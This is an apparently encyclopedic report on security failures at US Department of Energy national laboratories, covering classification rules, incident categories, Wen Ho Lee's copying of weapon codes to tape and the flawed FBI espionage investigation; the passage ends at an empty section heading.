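# Security Lapses at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratories

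## The laboratories, their secrets and the rules for guarding them

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. Much of their work is not secret, but three of them design the country's nuclear weapons and hold the related drawings, computer codes and test data. The laboratories have a long public record of failing to protect this material. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, copied weapon codes to an open network and to tapes. In 2000 two hard drives full of nuclear data went missing from the same laboratory. The former legislators Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed that loss for the president in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*. They could draw on the work of a panel that had already examined about 115 reports and investigations of the department's security from the previous 20 years. The department was still citing contractors for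 security violations in October 2026.

The laboratories' security record matters now because the government is placing AI systems there. An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Guarding them is similar to guarding a weapons code, because a thief can copy either file and leave the original in place. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) already lists the department's use of AI, in tasks such as vetting staff and developing software, among its areas of concern.

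### Laboratories, plants and test sites

Three of the laboratories are weapons laboratories. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia, with its main site in Albuquerque, engineers most of the rest of the weapon. The other 14 range from Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, to places such as Oak Ridge and Idaho, which don't design weapons but do classified work alongside open research.

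Several Energy Department sites have names similar to those of the 17 national laboratories, or are near them, but are not among them. Pantex, in Texas, assembles and dismantles warheads. Y-12, in Tennessee, makes their uranium parts a few miles from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Nevada National Security Sites include the old nuclear test site and outposts such as the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress set up inside the department after the Lee affair broke, oversees the weapons laboratories, the plants and the Nevada sites. A lapse at Pantex is therefore some evidence about the system of rules and supervision, but much weaker evidence about conduct at the laboratories.

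### Who runs them

The federal government owns the 17 laboratories and pays contractors to run 16 of them. Each contractor (a company, a university or a consortium) employs the laboratory's staff, including the people responsible for security. The government runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. Contracting out the laboratories' management dates from the Manhattan Project. Baker and Hamilton noted that in 2000 the University of California managed Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley, with 18,000 employees and about $3.2 billion a year in federal money. Consortia that include the university now run Los Alamos and Livermore, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia.

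This leaves a small federal staff watching a very large contractor workforce. *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026 by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the number of NNSA contractor employees at about 70,000. The agency's federal workforce peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 and had lost 236 people, or 11.9 percent, by the second quarter of fiscal 2026. That is roughly 40 contractor employees for every federal one, and only some of the federal staff work on security.

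Security rules bind a contractor through its contract. On 5 August 2026 the department approved a new master order, DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaced eight older ones. An old order still binds a contractor until someone formally changes the contract, so whether a laboratory broke a rule depends on what its contract contained on the day in question. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists the new order as added, and several old ones as removed, on 18 August. The new order was part of a wider revision of the department's rules. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 directives that the department revised or cancelled, 34 of them in Berkeley's own contract.

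### What makes information secret, and who may see it

DOE's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) separates classified information by its legal source. National security information is secret because an official classified it under an executive order. Restricted Data, which includes information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, is secret from the start under the Atomic Energy Act, so a Los Alamos physicist who works out a new detail of a warhead has produced Restricted Data before any official has looked at it. Two smaller categories under the same act cover certain information that the department shares with the military and information about foreign nuclear programmes. All classified information is also ranked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, in rising order of the harm that disclosure would do.

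A clearance is a finding, after a background investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. The department grants two types of its own, Q and L. A Q clearance can cover everything up to Top Secret Restricted Data, while an L clearance can cover Restricted Data only up to Confidential and other classified information up to Secret.

Neither clearance lets its holder look through classified information at will. The information security order in force until August 2026 (DOE 2015) required an appropriate clearance, any special approval the material called for, and need to know, which means that the person's job requires that particular information. For the most sensitive weapon data, the department adds compartments named "Sigma" plus a number. DOE's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) sets the general policy for such data, and DOE's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities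 and Designs* (2026) deals with Sigma 14 and 15, which concern the features that stop an unauthorized person from setting off a weapon. The written rules have treated breaches of these compartments seriously. Under DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024), the order on incidents that applied until the August 2026 overhaul, improperly showing Sigma 14 data to a colleague with a full Q clearance could rank in the same category as losing a classified document.

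The need-to-know principle is hard to reconcile with the work of a research institution. Baker and Hamilton wrote that good science needs open access to information and free argument across fields, while good security parcels information out in small pieces. They thought that the laboratories had managed this tension well for decades, with dramatic exceptions. Those exceptions fill most of the public record, which can make lapses seem more common than they were, because nobody publishes reports on classified files that were kept secure.

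### The life of a classified file

The first control applied before anyone had decided whether a file was classified. Under the DOE information security order, a weapon designer who saved the output of a simulation had to protect it at the highest classification level and category it might contain. In practice, this meant working on a computer authorized for that level. Any other computer was an unapproved system, even if it had a strong password.

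A derivative classifier, a colleague with training and formal authority, then compares the contents with written guidance and determines the classification level and category. Every final product that may contain classified information needs this review, and so does a draft when its author is unsure. Under the DOE classification order, a classifier who makes a mistake based on a reasonable reading of the guidance faces no penalty, presumably because the risk of one would encourage overclassification.

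The file then gets its markings, so that later users know what kind of information it contains. Drafts need these markings too, along with the label "Draft" or "Working Paper". Marking matters because someone who opens an unmarked file has no warning that it should never be sent by ordinary email.

Classified files on a server stay on the classified network. Paper and removable media (disks, tapes, drives and memory sticks) go into an approved safe, a vault or an alarmed room built to a similar standard. Some items also fall under accountability, a system in which each item is listed in a register and someone checks the register against the shelf. These checks reveal when an item is missing, which could otherwise go unnoticed for a long time, but they don't prevent theft. The DOE manual of January 1999, from the period of the Los Alamos cases, already treated accountability as a separate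 control from storage.

When the designer takes a printout from the safe, he or she must put a cover sheet on it and keep it out of sight of anyone who doesn't have both clearance and a need to know. Personal phones and cameras are controlled articles, which need approval before they enter a secure area. DOE gave an example of gross negligence in which an employee absent-mindedly carries such a device into a secure area and sets it down beside a classified terminal.

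Copies need the same protection as the original. Before sending one elsewhere, the designer must confirm that the recipient is allowed to have it, and must then use a network approved for classified traffic, an approved mail channel or an authorized courier. These rules are hardest to enforce for removable media. Baker and Hamilton were already worried in 2000 about large concentrations of weapon information in "highly portable, easily-concealable forms", and pocket-sized drives now hold far more than they did then.

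The last control is destruction by a method that leaves nothing to recover. DOE's *Classified Matter Protection and Control* (2017) lists the telephone number of a central destruction facility in Germantown, Maryland, where headquarters staff can make an appointment. The older information security order also allowed permanent burial, with federal approval. Every earlier control applies until the file is destroyed or buried, or an official declassifies it.

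The department's main security order no longer contains much of this detail. The DOE order of August 2026 refers contractors to federal regulations for marking, storage and destruction, and leaves local procedures to a security plan that a federal official must approve for each site. The change is meant to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with protection in proportion to risk. Berkeley Lab told its staff that modernization did not mean a weaker commitment from the department. The department can fine a contractor for breaking an approved plan.

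Still, the new order relies on sites to judge their own risks well. Eight months earlier, the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments had reported that sites "do not always identify and effectively communicate security risks", and that some of the analysis behind their security programmes did not cover all their assets and operations. It is too early to know whether the order will make this better or worse. Site security plans are generally not public, so when something goes wrong, outsiders will find it harder to see what the rules were.

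### What counts as an incident

The department calls an event that may have put protected information at risk an "incident of security concern". Under the DOE order of 2024, these incidents included missing weapon data, unlocked doors, drones over a site and peaceful demonstrations of more than 20 people.

A count of incidents is therefore not very informative, and comparisons of counts between sites or years are even less so. In *Incidents of Security Concern Update*, a briefing on proposed changes to the rules, Johnson and Seligman (2023) said the changes were meant to stop similar or even identical events "being reported differently at different locations". The rules have also changed repeatedly. The department issued a separate order on incidents (DOE 2004) and later merged it into a broader one, and new versions followed in 2024 and 2026.

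Readers can better judge how serious a lapse was by what investigators could establish about the information. Four outcomes are easy to confuse, and official labels do not always distinguish them.

| Outcome | What investigators can show | Term in the 2024 order | Term in the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | Someone breached a procedure, but compromise did not happen or is unlikely | Usually a "procedural interest" incident | Infraction |
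| Item unaccounted for | Nobody can find it | Loss | Violation |
| Possible compromise | An unauthorized person may have had access, and the evidence cannot settle it | Suspected compromise, then potential compromise | Violation |
| Proven disclosure | An unauthorized person received the information | Compromise | Violation |

Breaking a rule can be harmless. In one DOE example, classified information turns up on an unapproved government computer, but the system's records show that only people with the right clearance opened it. The likelihood of compromise is then "remote", and the matter usually stays in Category B, the lower of two categories.

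Federal rules require a laboratory to presume that a missing item is lost if a reasonable search fails to find it. This presumption is a precaution and does not show that the item was stolen, since it may only have been misplaced.

Possible compromise is the hardest outcome to interpret, because the department uses similar terms for different stages of an inquiry. A compromise is "suspected" while the inquiry is open, and "potential" if the inquiry ends with disclosure still an obvious possibility but no way to show whether it happened. The DOE order told officials to treat a potential compromise as a compromise. That is sensible for limiting damage, but it means that an incident can be officially recorded as serious without any evidence that a secret reached anyone.

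Even "compromise" is slightly broader than proven disclosure, since it also covers information that the department has permanently lost control of.

The case of the Los Alamos hard drives went far down the table without reaching the bottom row. The laboratory's director learned on 1 June 2000 that nobody had been able to account for the drives for at least 24 days. They turned up on 16 June behind a photocopier, inside the division's security perimeter but outside the vault where they belonged. The case involved a security lapse, missing items and a possible compromise. But Baker and Hamilton could not say whether the drives had been behind the copier all along or someone had put them back, and they drew no conclusion about what had happened to them in between.

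The 2026 order has only the two labels in the last column, so a lost disk and a secret in the hands of a foreign service are both "violations". (A notice of violation is different. It is the document the government uses to cite a contractor.) The order also has each site's designated security authority, who may be a contractor employee, develop the local criteria, subject to the federally approved plan. Under the 2024 rules, a site had five business days to categorize an event, and had to choose the highest appropriate category if it was still unsure. Officials had to grade a loss or compromise on the facts at the time it occurred, and could not lower the grade because of what happened afterwards.

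Four outside bodies recur in the record:

- The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, audits and inspects the laboratories and reports to the Secretary of Energy and Congress.
- The Office of Enterprise Assessments, also part of the department but independent of the sites, tests their security and brings penalty cases against contractors.
- The Government Accountability Office audits the department on behalf of Congress.
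- The FBI investigates suspected espionage and other crimes under the Atomic Energy Act.

Most incidents never get that far. The laboratory's own inquiry officials, often contractor employees, establish the facts and write the closing report. The 2024 order required any inquiry official who suspected a crime or the involvement of a foreign power to stop the inquiry, write down the circumstances so far, and hand everything to the site's federal security official, who would bring in law enforcement or counterintelligence.

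## How Wen Ho Lee copied weapon codes to an open network and to tape

Between 1993 and 1997 Wen Ho Lee copied much of Los Alamos's weapon design software, and the data needed to run it, out of the classified computer system. He moved most of it to an open network and from there to portable tapes. In 1997 he copied one more set of files directly from a classified machine to tape. The government counted ten tapes that held classified data, and investigators recovered three of them.

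The copying is unusually well documented, because the computers logged it and Lee kept step-by-step notes. No jury heard the evidence, since Lee pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts against him, but by then the copying itself was hardly in dispute. Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh (2000) told two Senate committees in their *Statement for the Record* that Lee's lawyers had admitted the transfers before the indictment and contested only his intent.

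### X Division and its files

Lee worked from the early 1980s until December 1998 in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons and had the tightest security at Los Alamos. He was a hydrodynamicist, a specialist in how materials flow. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), he was on a team that worked on five of the codes used to develop weapons.

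A thermonuclear weapon has two stages. In the primary, chemical explosives and nuclear material start a nuclear reaction, and the energy from it sets off fusion in the secondary. X Division simulated both stages on computers, which took three kinds of file. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Indictment* of December 1999 defines them:

- Source codes are the programs. They simulate the burning of the explosive, the movement of neutrons and radiation, the fusion burn and so on.
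- Input decks, also called input files, describe a particular weapon at the moment before detonation, including its exact dimensions and materials.
- Data files describe how materials behave at different temperatures and densities, for example how much pressure they exert and how readily they absorb neutrons.

*Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes* (Reno and Freeh, 2000) listed libraries of data from nuclear tests among the material. Testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee put the number of tests at more than 1,000.

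Lee packed the files into 19 archives. According to the indictment, 15 contained Secret Restricted Data and four were Confidential. One held the latest code for designing secondaries. Another held a version of the same code for an ordinary Sun workstation, which lacked some of the physics but would run without changes. A third contained two complete design codes, one for each stage, and 23 input decks for primaries. The archives also included a program for calculating a primary's yield, with correction factors taken from tested weapons. Several archives contained mostly harmless material; in one, 22 of the 25 files were unclassified.

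### From the classified side to the open side

In 1993 the laboratory divided its computers into four colour-coded partitions. The green partition was for unclassified work, and its users needed no clearance. The red partition was for classified work, and its users needed a Q clearance, which Lee had. All four partitions shared one storage system, the Common File System. Every file in it carried a classification level, and users in the green partition could not open files with a higher level, so classified files were protected from them only if the files were labelled correctly.

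The laboratory also had an honest need to move files downward. The red computers were more powerful, so scientists often ran unclassified jobs on them and then had to bring the results back. A computer called Machine C existed for this purpose. Reno and Freeh and the indictment describe how Lee used it in 1993 and 1994:

1. He gathered classified files in his own red directories and packed them into archives.
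2. He saved each archive again with a typed command that set its classification level to "unclassified".
3. He used Machine C to move the relabelled archive out of the red partition.
4. He saved it in a green directory, and usually deleted the mislabelled copy left on the red side.

In some cases he moved the files first and packed them on a green machine.

A check of the files' contents should have stopped the second step, but according to the indictment, the cleared user, in this case Lee, was responsible for that check. The system also had reasonable safeguards against accidents such as a mistyped command, but they were weak against a cleared scientist who was willing to label files falsely. Reno and Freeh said that Lee had to override default settings and that, according to the logs, he spent hours on failed attempts before he succeeded.

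Lee also removed the classification markings from paper documents. Investigators found three of these classified documents in his office. He had covered the stamp on one while photocopying it, cut the markings off another and deleted them from the third before printing it.

The third and fourth steps should have attracted attention afterwards. The system recorded every transfer under the user's personal number, along with the file's contents. A monitoring program, Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Recording (NADIR), profiled each scientist's normal computer use and flagged departures from it. NADIR flagged Lee's transfers in 1993, but nobody followed up or told the FBI or the department's counterintelligence staff.

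The department later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that NADIR was new at the time, that many scientists were moving data because of a change in the computing environment, and that the program flagged an average of 180 users a week. That is more than 9,000 alerts a year, so it is easy to see why one got lost. The committee thought that counterintelligence staff could at least have compared the alerts with a list of people already under investigation. This would not have helped in 1993, when Lee was not under investigation. It might have helped in 1994, when the FBI opened an inquiry into him, but the NADIR records for that year are missing.

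### Up to six years on the open network

The first files reached the green side in 1993, and Lee began deleting them on 20 January 1999, three days after an FBI interview, so some had been there for up to six years. In 1995 the laboratory split the Common File System into separate red and green systems on separate networks. The split did not affect Lee's files, which were already on the green side and labeled unclassified.

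By 10 February 1999 Lee had deleted more than 360 files. The system kept backup copies for some days. When he noticed this, he phoned the computer help desk, which explained how to remove them. Los Alamos specialists still recovered the archives by the end of March. FBI agent Robert Messemer testified that the bureau had come within days of losing them permanently.

While the files were on the green network, uncleared users could not browse them because Lee's directories required his login. But the network was connected to the internet, and Reno and Freeh said that anyone in the world with Lee's user number and password could have opened the files, as could a hacker who broke in. Lee himself connected from home, and he phoned the help desk in February 1999 because the connection kept dropping. His lead lawyer, Mark Holscher, argued that three passwords protected the files and that Lee might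 have moved them to avoid opening and closing a safe every morning and night. Stephen Younger, who ran the laboratory's nuclear weapons work, replied that the number of security levels didn't matter if the system was open to the public. *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (Daté, 2000) reported both arguments from the bail hearing.

Younger's answer overstates things a little, because a password gives some protection. But it gives far less than the rules required, and nobody has shown that it kept intruders out. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited a press figure of more than 300 foreign attacks on the department's unclassified systems between October 1997 and June 1998. That figure covers the whole department and isn't evidence that any attacker got into Los Alamos, let alone into Lee's directories. In May 1999 a laboratory official gave investigators a report on whether files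 had moved from those directories to outside computers, but the committee's chronology does not include the result. There is no public evidence that an outsider took the files.

### Onto tape

The files on the open network were still on the laboratory's own machines, and Lee needed a tape drive to make a copy he could carry. In 1993 and 1994, individual scientists in X Division did not have tape drives and could copy files to tape only with the help of a division computer specialist. This was a useful control because a second person would know about the copy.

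Lee avoided it by going to a colleague in T Division, another part of the laboratory, who had a Sun workstation with a tape drive. X Division was behind a guarded fence, but the workstation was in a trailer whose doors often stood open around the clock, according to testimony that Daté reported. The colleague taught Lee how to make tapes and left him a login name and password on a piece of paper. Messemer first testified that Lee had said he wanted to copy a résumé, but later corrected his testimony to say that Lee had mentioned only wanting to download some files.

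The workstation could not connect to the red partition, but Lee had already moved the files to the green one. He copied 17 of the 19 archives to nine tapes, working in the evenings and at weekends. Reno and Freeh said the work took nearly 40 hours, spread over 70 days.

Lee (2000) admitted to making one of these copies in *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*. He stated that in 1994 he used an unsecure T Division computer to put "File 14" onto "Tape L", and that he knew he was not permitted to have the tape outside X Division. According to the indictment, File 14 contained the source code of a program for testing how radiation moves, along with the libraries needed to run it.

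By 1997 Lee no longer needed to relabel files, use Machine C or visit the trailer. The laboratory had changed its policy to let users attach tape drives directly to classified computers, and its computer staff had put one on his. He used it to copy a current weapon design code and its supporting libraries to a tape he called Tape N. The FBI was by then investigating him as its main suspect in an espionage case.

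This lapse is the hardest in the case to excuse. The red partition's main protection against copying had been the lack of an easy way to get data out, and the laboratory gave up that protection for convenience.

The government put the total at about 806 megabytes, slightly more than a compact disc of the time could hold, and equated it to more than 400,000 pages.

### Counting the tapes

Published accounts disagree about how many tapes Lee made and how many are missing, mainly because they count different things.

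| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 made | Government court filing, quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee | Tapes from 1993 and 1994 that held classified archives |
| 10 made | Reno and Freeh | The same nine, plus Tape N from 1997 |
| 14 made | Lee's notebook, as described by Reno and Freeh | Every tape Lee listed, A to N, whether or not it held anything classified |
| 15 made | Daté | Nine tapes described as missing, plus six found in Lee's office |
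| 7 missing | Reno and Freeh; Senate Judiciary Committee | The ten classified tapes, less three that the FBI found |
| 9 missing | Daté | Probably the nine tapes from 1993 and 1994, as if none had turned up |
| 14 or more missing | Reno and Freeh | The seven missing tapes, plus a possible copy of each |

The best-supported figures are ten tapes made and seven missing. The FBI found six tapes in Lee's T Division office, and three of them held classified data or had once held it, which leaves seven of the ten missing. The higher figures in Daté, from January 2000, seem to come from counting the nine classified tapes and the six found tapes as separate groups, although some tapes belonged to both.

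In September 2000, just before his plea hearing, Lee disclosed for the first time that he had copied at least some of the tapes. The last row of the table is based on this disclosure. Reno and Freeh concluded that 14 or more tapes could be missing, but that figure assumes he copied all seven, which nobody has established.

Lee says he destroyed the tapes, but his side's account changed over time. In June 1999 his lawyers told prosecutors that he had put only unclassified data on tape, and when prosecutors showed them otherwise, they said any such tapes no longer existed. After his plea, Lee told investigators that the tapes were still in his X Division office on 23 December 1998, the day the laboratory revoked his access to the division.

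Some of the evidence fits this account. Door records show that he tried to get back into X Division five times within minutes that evening, again at 3:31 the next morning, and almost 20 times in all by 10 February. He seems to have sometimes slipped in behind colleagues. In February he used a colleague's tape drive to erase three classified files from one of the tapes that the FBI later found. So he was getting rid of evidence, but this doesn't prove that he destroyed the missing tapes or that nobody had copied them first.

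The Senate Judiciary Committee raised another possibility, that the tapes were in a box Lee had asked a colleague to fetch from his old office. The colleague took the box to laboratory security, which had questions about some of the contents. The committee thought security staff might have handed the tapes back without knowing what was on them. The FBI did not answer the committee's question about this.

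The tapes are therefore unaccounted for, and their contents may have been compromised. Nobody has proved that they were, and Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had found no direct evidence that Lee gave classified information to a foreign government.

### How much the files were worth

At the bail hearing in December 1999, Younger testified that the codes and data, in the hands of someone who knew how to use them, could "change the global strategic balance". Reno and Freeh described the material as the complete weapon design capability of Los Alamos, the product of about 50 years of work. The government said in a filing that a group without its own weapon scientists could use the material to design a credible nuclear explosive. A country with some experience could improve its bombs, and an advanced nuclear power could look for weaknesses in American warheads that would help its missile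 defences, according to the filing.

Paul Robinson, the president of Sandia, said in August 2000 that Lee had arranged the tapes carefully, placing the subroutines each design code needed right after it. Robinson feared that another country could use the tapes to develop warheads small enough to fit in re-entry vehicles about the size of traffic cones, which missile defences would struggle to stop.

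The defence had distinguished weapon scientists of its own, including Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. Its case rested partly on how the government had treated the files. They were Secret rather than Top Secret, so the rules allowed staff to send them double-wrapped by registered mail. When Lee copied them, they were also in a handling category called Protect as Restricted Data (PARD). The department used PARD for computer output that people could not readily recognize as classified or unclassified because of its "high volume of output and low density of potentially classified data".

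PARD was a way of handling data whose status was uncertain, and it did not make the data unclassified. Information on weapon design is Restricted Data by law from the moment someone produces it. The definition of PARD also fits long printouts of numbers much better than it fits source code or an input deck. Some later accounts make too much of the category. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on suspected nuclear espionage, describes the information as "not classified at the time". The category does show that the laboratory had not been guarding these files as if the strategic balance depended on them.

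The defence also planned to argue at trial that most of the material was already public, that some of the codes had flaws, and that they were hard to use without manuals, which were not on the tapes. One of the government's own technical advisers had been more cautious than Younger, telling the FBI in April 1999 that the files would not be enough for a foreign power to build or duplicate American weapons, though they would save it years of research and testing.

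The contents of the archives weaken the argument about manuals. One archive contained an index explaining the variables and structure of its code, and another held material data in a plain format that any computer could read. The workstation version of the secondary code didn't need a supercomputer. Even so, Younger assumed a skilled user in his warning, and having the tapes would not give someone that skill.

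John Richter, a weapon designer who testified for Lee, said that 99 percent of the information was unclassified, which became the defence's most quoted number. In October 2000 he told senators that he stood by this figure for the codes but had been wrong if he had seemed to include the data on materials. He accepted that the input decks were important, but still thought that losing the tapes would be "marginally harmful, at worst". A percentage is a poor measure of the information's importance, because a few pages of exact dimensions can matter more than thousands of pages of ordinary physics.

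The judge, James Parker, wrote in August 2000 that he faced "radically divergent opinions" from distinguished scientists, and found the files less valuable and less sensitive than the government had first led him to believe. The Senate Judiciary Committee found the government's witnesses more convincing, and Reno and Freeh pointed out that the defence experts had not reviewed the tapes themselves. The evidence suggests that the files would have been a serious gain for a state that already had a weapons programme. Whether they could shift the strategic balance depended on who had them and what else that person knew, and no trial tested the claim that they could.

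### The changes of 1999

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson halted classified computing at the three weapons laboratories for part of April 1999, a month after Los Alamos dismissed Lee. The laboratories retrained their staff and tightened the controls on moving files from classified to unclassified computers.

These measures dealt with the route that Lee had used in 1993 and 1994, but scientists still had to bring unclassified results out of the classified system, and someone still had to judge honestly what was in each file. A barrier between networks would not have stopped Lee from making Tape N, because he made it without moving files from one network to the other. Only control over drives and removable media could have stopped him. Whoever moved the two hard drives that went missing from Los Alamos in 2000 also had no need to transfer files.

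## How the espionage investigation of Lee failed

The FBI investigated Lee as a possible spy from 1982 to 1984, from 1994 to 1995 and from 1996 to 1999. He was copying weapon files during the second and third investigations, and the agents didn't notice. From 1996 they mainly tried to find out who had given China information about the W-88, an American warhead, and they never showed that it was Lee.

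Most of the public detail comes from two reviews. Attorney General Reno ordered the first in May 1999 from a team led by Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, which conducted about 170 interviews and finished a year later. The Department of Justice's summary of that review, *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, rates only the first of the three investigations as competent. The second review is a 2001 report issued under the Senate Judiciary Committee's name, but it is closer to the personal verdict of Arlen Specter, the Republican who had chaired the subcommittee responsible. In *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, Specter (2001) told the Senate that the subcommittee had been unable to reach bipartisan agreement on a report.

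### What China had obtained

The W-88 is the warhead on the American submarine-launched Trident II missile. By 1995 Energy Department scientists worried that China's nuclear tests showed surprisingly advanced designs. That year someone approached the CIA outside China and handed over a cache of Chinese documents. One of them, 74 pages long and dated 1988, contained dozens of facts about American warheads, including the W-88, mostly in a two-page chart. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had directed this "walk-in", but its analysts still thought the document contained real American design information.

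A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported in May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on the W-88 and six other American warheads (Congressional Research Service, 2000). Few disputed that China had some classified information, but experts disagreed about how valuable it was and whether it explained the progress of China's own weapons.

The range of suspects depended on how much China had learned about the W-88 warhead. If it had the whole design, the obvious suspect was an insider at Los Alamos, which had designed the warhead, but a few facts could have come from many people in many places. A panel of weapon experts that the Energy Department convened in 1995 found firm evidence only of a limited leak. But department officials overstated the leak when they described the panel's findings to the FBI. The FBI had declined an invitation to take part in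 the panel's work, so it had no account of its own to check theirs against.

### From three lists to one couple

The department opened what it called an administrative inquiry in September 1995. It assigned one investigator of its own and borrowed an FBI agent, who worked on the case for only a few weeks. Thompson and Lieberman (1999), the two senators who led the Governmental Affairs Committee, described the method in *Department of Energy, FBI, and Department of Justice Handling*. The investigators dated the leak to between 1984 and 1988 and judged Los Alamos the most likely source. They then tried to compare three lists of its staff: those with access to the W-88 information, those who had travelled to China in those years, and those who had dealt with visiting Chinese delegations. The laboratory's records were too poor to produce the third list. Among the people left, Lee and his wife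 Sylvia, who also worked at the laboratory, stood out. She had made unusual efforts to involve herself with Chinese visitors, and he had been an espionage suspect before.

The inquiry was reasonable as an initial screening. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's internal review by Bellows's team, traces what went wrong with it. In eight months, the investigators held three substantial interviews and spent about four weeks on records at Los Alamos and Livermore. They did not examine Sandia, the Energy Department's headquarters, or Pantex and Colorado's Rocky Flats, which are weapons plants rather than national laboratories. The investigators dropped Livermore from consideration because a scientist there misunderstood a question about dates.

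The loaned FBI agent knew how much work remained. In March 1996 he wrote a plan for the full investigation he expected to come next, including further checks at six sites. The Energy Department investigator kept part of this plan in the signed report, which was marked "pending", and warned that the team still had to review records at several other locations.

Officials edited the report before sending it to the FBI. They removed the plan and the warning, changed "pending" to "closed", and dropped a third suspect without new evidence. They also added a sentence calling the Lees "the most logical suspects". The FBI agent's name was on the cover, but nobody had shown him this version.

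The FBI received the report on 28 May 1996 and opened a full investigation of the Lees two days later. It opened no investigation of anyone else. Later, an FBI supervisor who arrived in Albuquerque called the report "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects. A Clinton administration official told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that the Bellows review raised the "scary question" of whether the FBI had overlooked other people.

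Specter judged the inquiry less harshly, because even its final version left open the possibility of other suspects and urged the FBI to take the lead. He thought the FBI should have treated it as a starting point. That criticism is fair, since the FBI had the expertise to see the gaps, but it doesn't excuse the editing that hid the largest one.

### The contacts that made Lee a suspect

Bellows's team thought that Lee deserved an investigation, but not as the only suspect. The reasons to investigate him went back to December 1982, when he called a former Livermore scientist whom the FBI suspected of passing secrets to China. Lee offered to find out who had "squealed". The FBI was tapping the scientist's phone and recorded the call, but Lee later denied the contact to FBI agents.

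Lee then explained that he had thought the scientist was in trouble for sending papers to Taiwan, as Lee himself had done. Lee's papers were unclassified but were stamped to forbid foreign distribution. He took a polygraph test, which the FBI considered satisfactory, and met the other suspect on the FBI's behalf. The FBI closed the case in March 1984. It never formally gave the Energy Department the damaging information it had collected; if it had, Lee might have lost his clearance.

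Lee travelled to China on laboratory business in 1986 and 1988 and visited the institute that designs Chinese nuclear weapons. He reported whom he had met there but left out one scientist. In 1994 that scientist, by then a senior figure in China's weapons programme, came to Los Alamos, greeted Lee, and made it clear to others that Lee had been helpful. The FBI also had a report that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with software and calculations. The codes he was known to have discussed with them were unclassified.

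The FBI opened a preliminary inquiry into Lee in April 1994. It concerned computer codes, and Lee was moving weapon codes to the open network that same spring, so it was a better lead than the W-88 ever became. But the agents did not look at his computer. In November 1995 they closed the inquiry to wait for the Energy Department's findings, and when they resumed, they were looking for the source of the W-88 information.

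### A computer the FBI could have searched

In November 1996 the FBI's Albuquerque office asked whether it could search Lee's computer. An agent asked the laboratory's counterintelligence officer, Terry Craig, whether Lee had agreed to monitoring. Craig checked one training programme, found that Lee's division had not yet completed it, and said no. He also said, wrongly, that the division's computers displayed no warning about monitoring. An FBI lawyer then advised that agents would need a warrant.

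Lee had signed a form on 19 April 1995 stating that use of the system was "expressed consent" to monitoring and recording. Craig learned of the form only in 1999. The FBI agent had papers from Craig describing the laboratory's right to inspect its machines, but never sent them to headquarters. The agent told the senators that he "got involved in many other things".

Thompson and Lieberman were unsure whether the 1995 form would have permitted a full search. But Bellows's team concluded in the Department of Justice's *Final Report Attorney General's Review Team* (2000) that agents could lawfully have searched the computer without a warrant in 1996, 1997 or 1998, and probably in 1994 as well. The conclusion is less certain for 1994 because Lee had not yet signed the 1995 form, although an earlier version already said that security officers could audit users' files.

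The search would not have required great skill. An FBI agent on the case told the reviewers that laboratory scientists would have recognized the files as classified from their names alone, and that the logs of the transfers were available in 1994 and 1996. Agents didn't ask because they wanted to put Lee under secret surveillance and feared that questions at the laboratory would alert him. This kept them away from the people who could have told them about the form.

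### The refused surveillance request

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a special court authorize secret surveillance of an American. The government must show probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, a much lower standard than proof of guilt. The FBI sent its request for surveillance of Lee to the Justice Department on 30 June 1997. Lawyers there drafted three versions of an application and on 12 August told the FBI that the evidence was insufficient.

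The lawyers had two main objections. Much of the evidence was old, and the law required them to show that Lee was currently spying. More fundamentally, the FBI had not investigated the other people on the Energy Department's list. Several of them had also had access to the W-88 information and travelled to China, so the lawyers could not tell whether Lee stood out.

The FBI appealed to Reno in person, which had apparently never happened before. She passed the matter to Daniel Seikaly, an official who had never worked on such an application. He agreed with the refusal without consulting the FBI and did not report back to her.

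Specter (2000), in *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, called the refusal the most serious mistake of the period. Officials told his subcommittee that the court approved about 800 warrants a year and that nobody could remember it rejecting one. Bellows's team agreed that the application met the legal standard. But they also found that it repeated the Energy Department's misstatements about the leak, so nobody who knew the true facts could have submitted it to a court. The lawyers had applied too strict a standard, although they had correctly identified the weakest part of the case.

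Specter argued that surveillance could have stopped Lee's copying in 1997. This seems optimistic, because the FBI had not asked for permission to search his computer, and taps on his phone might have revealed nothing about the files. Under a December 2000 law, if the FBI director asks the attorney general to review a surveillance request, the attorney general must explain any refusal in writing and recommend ways to improve the request.

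### Sixteen more months with access

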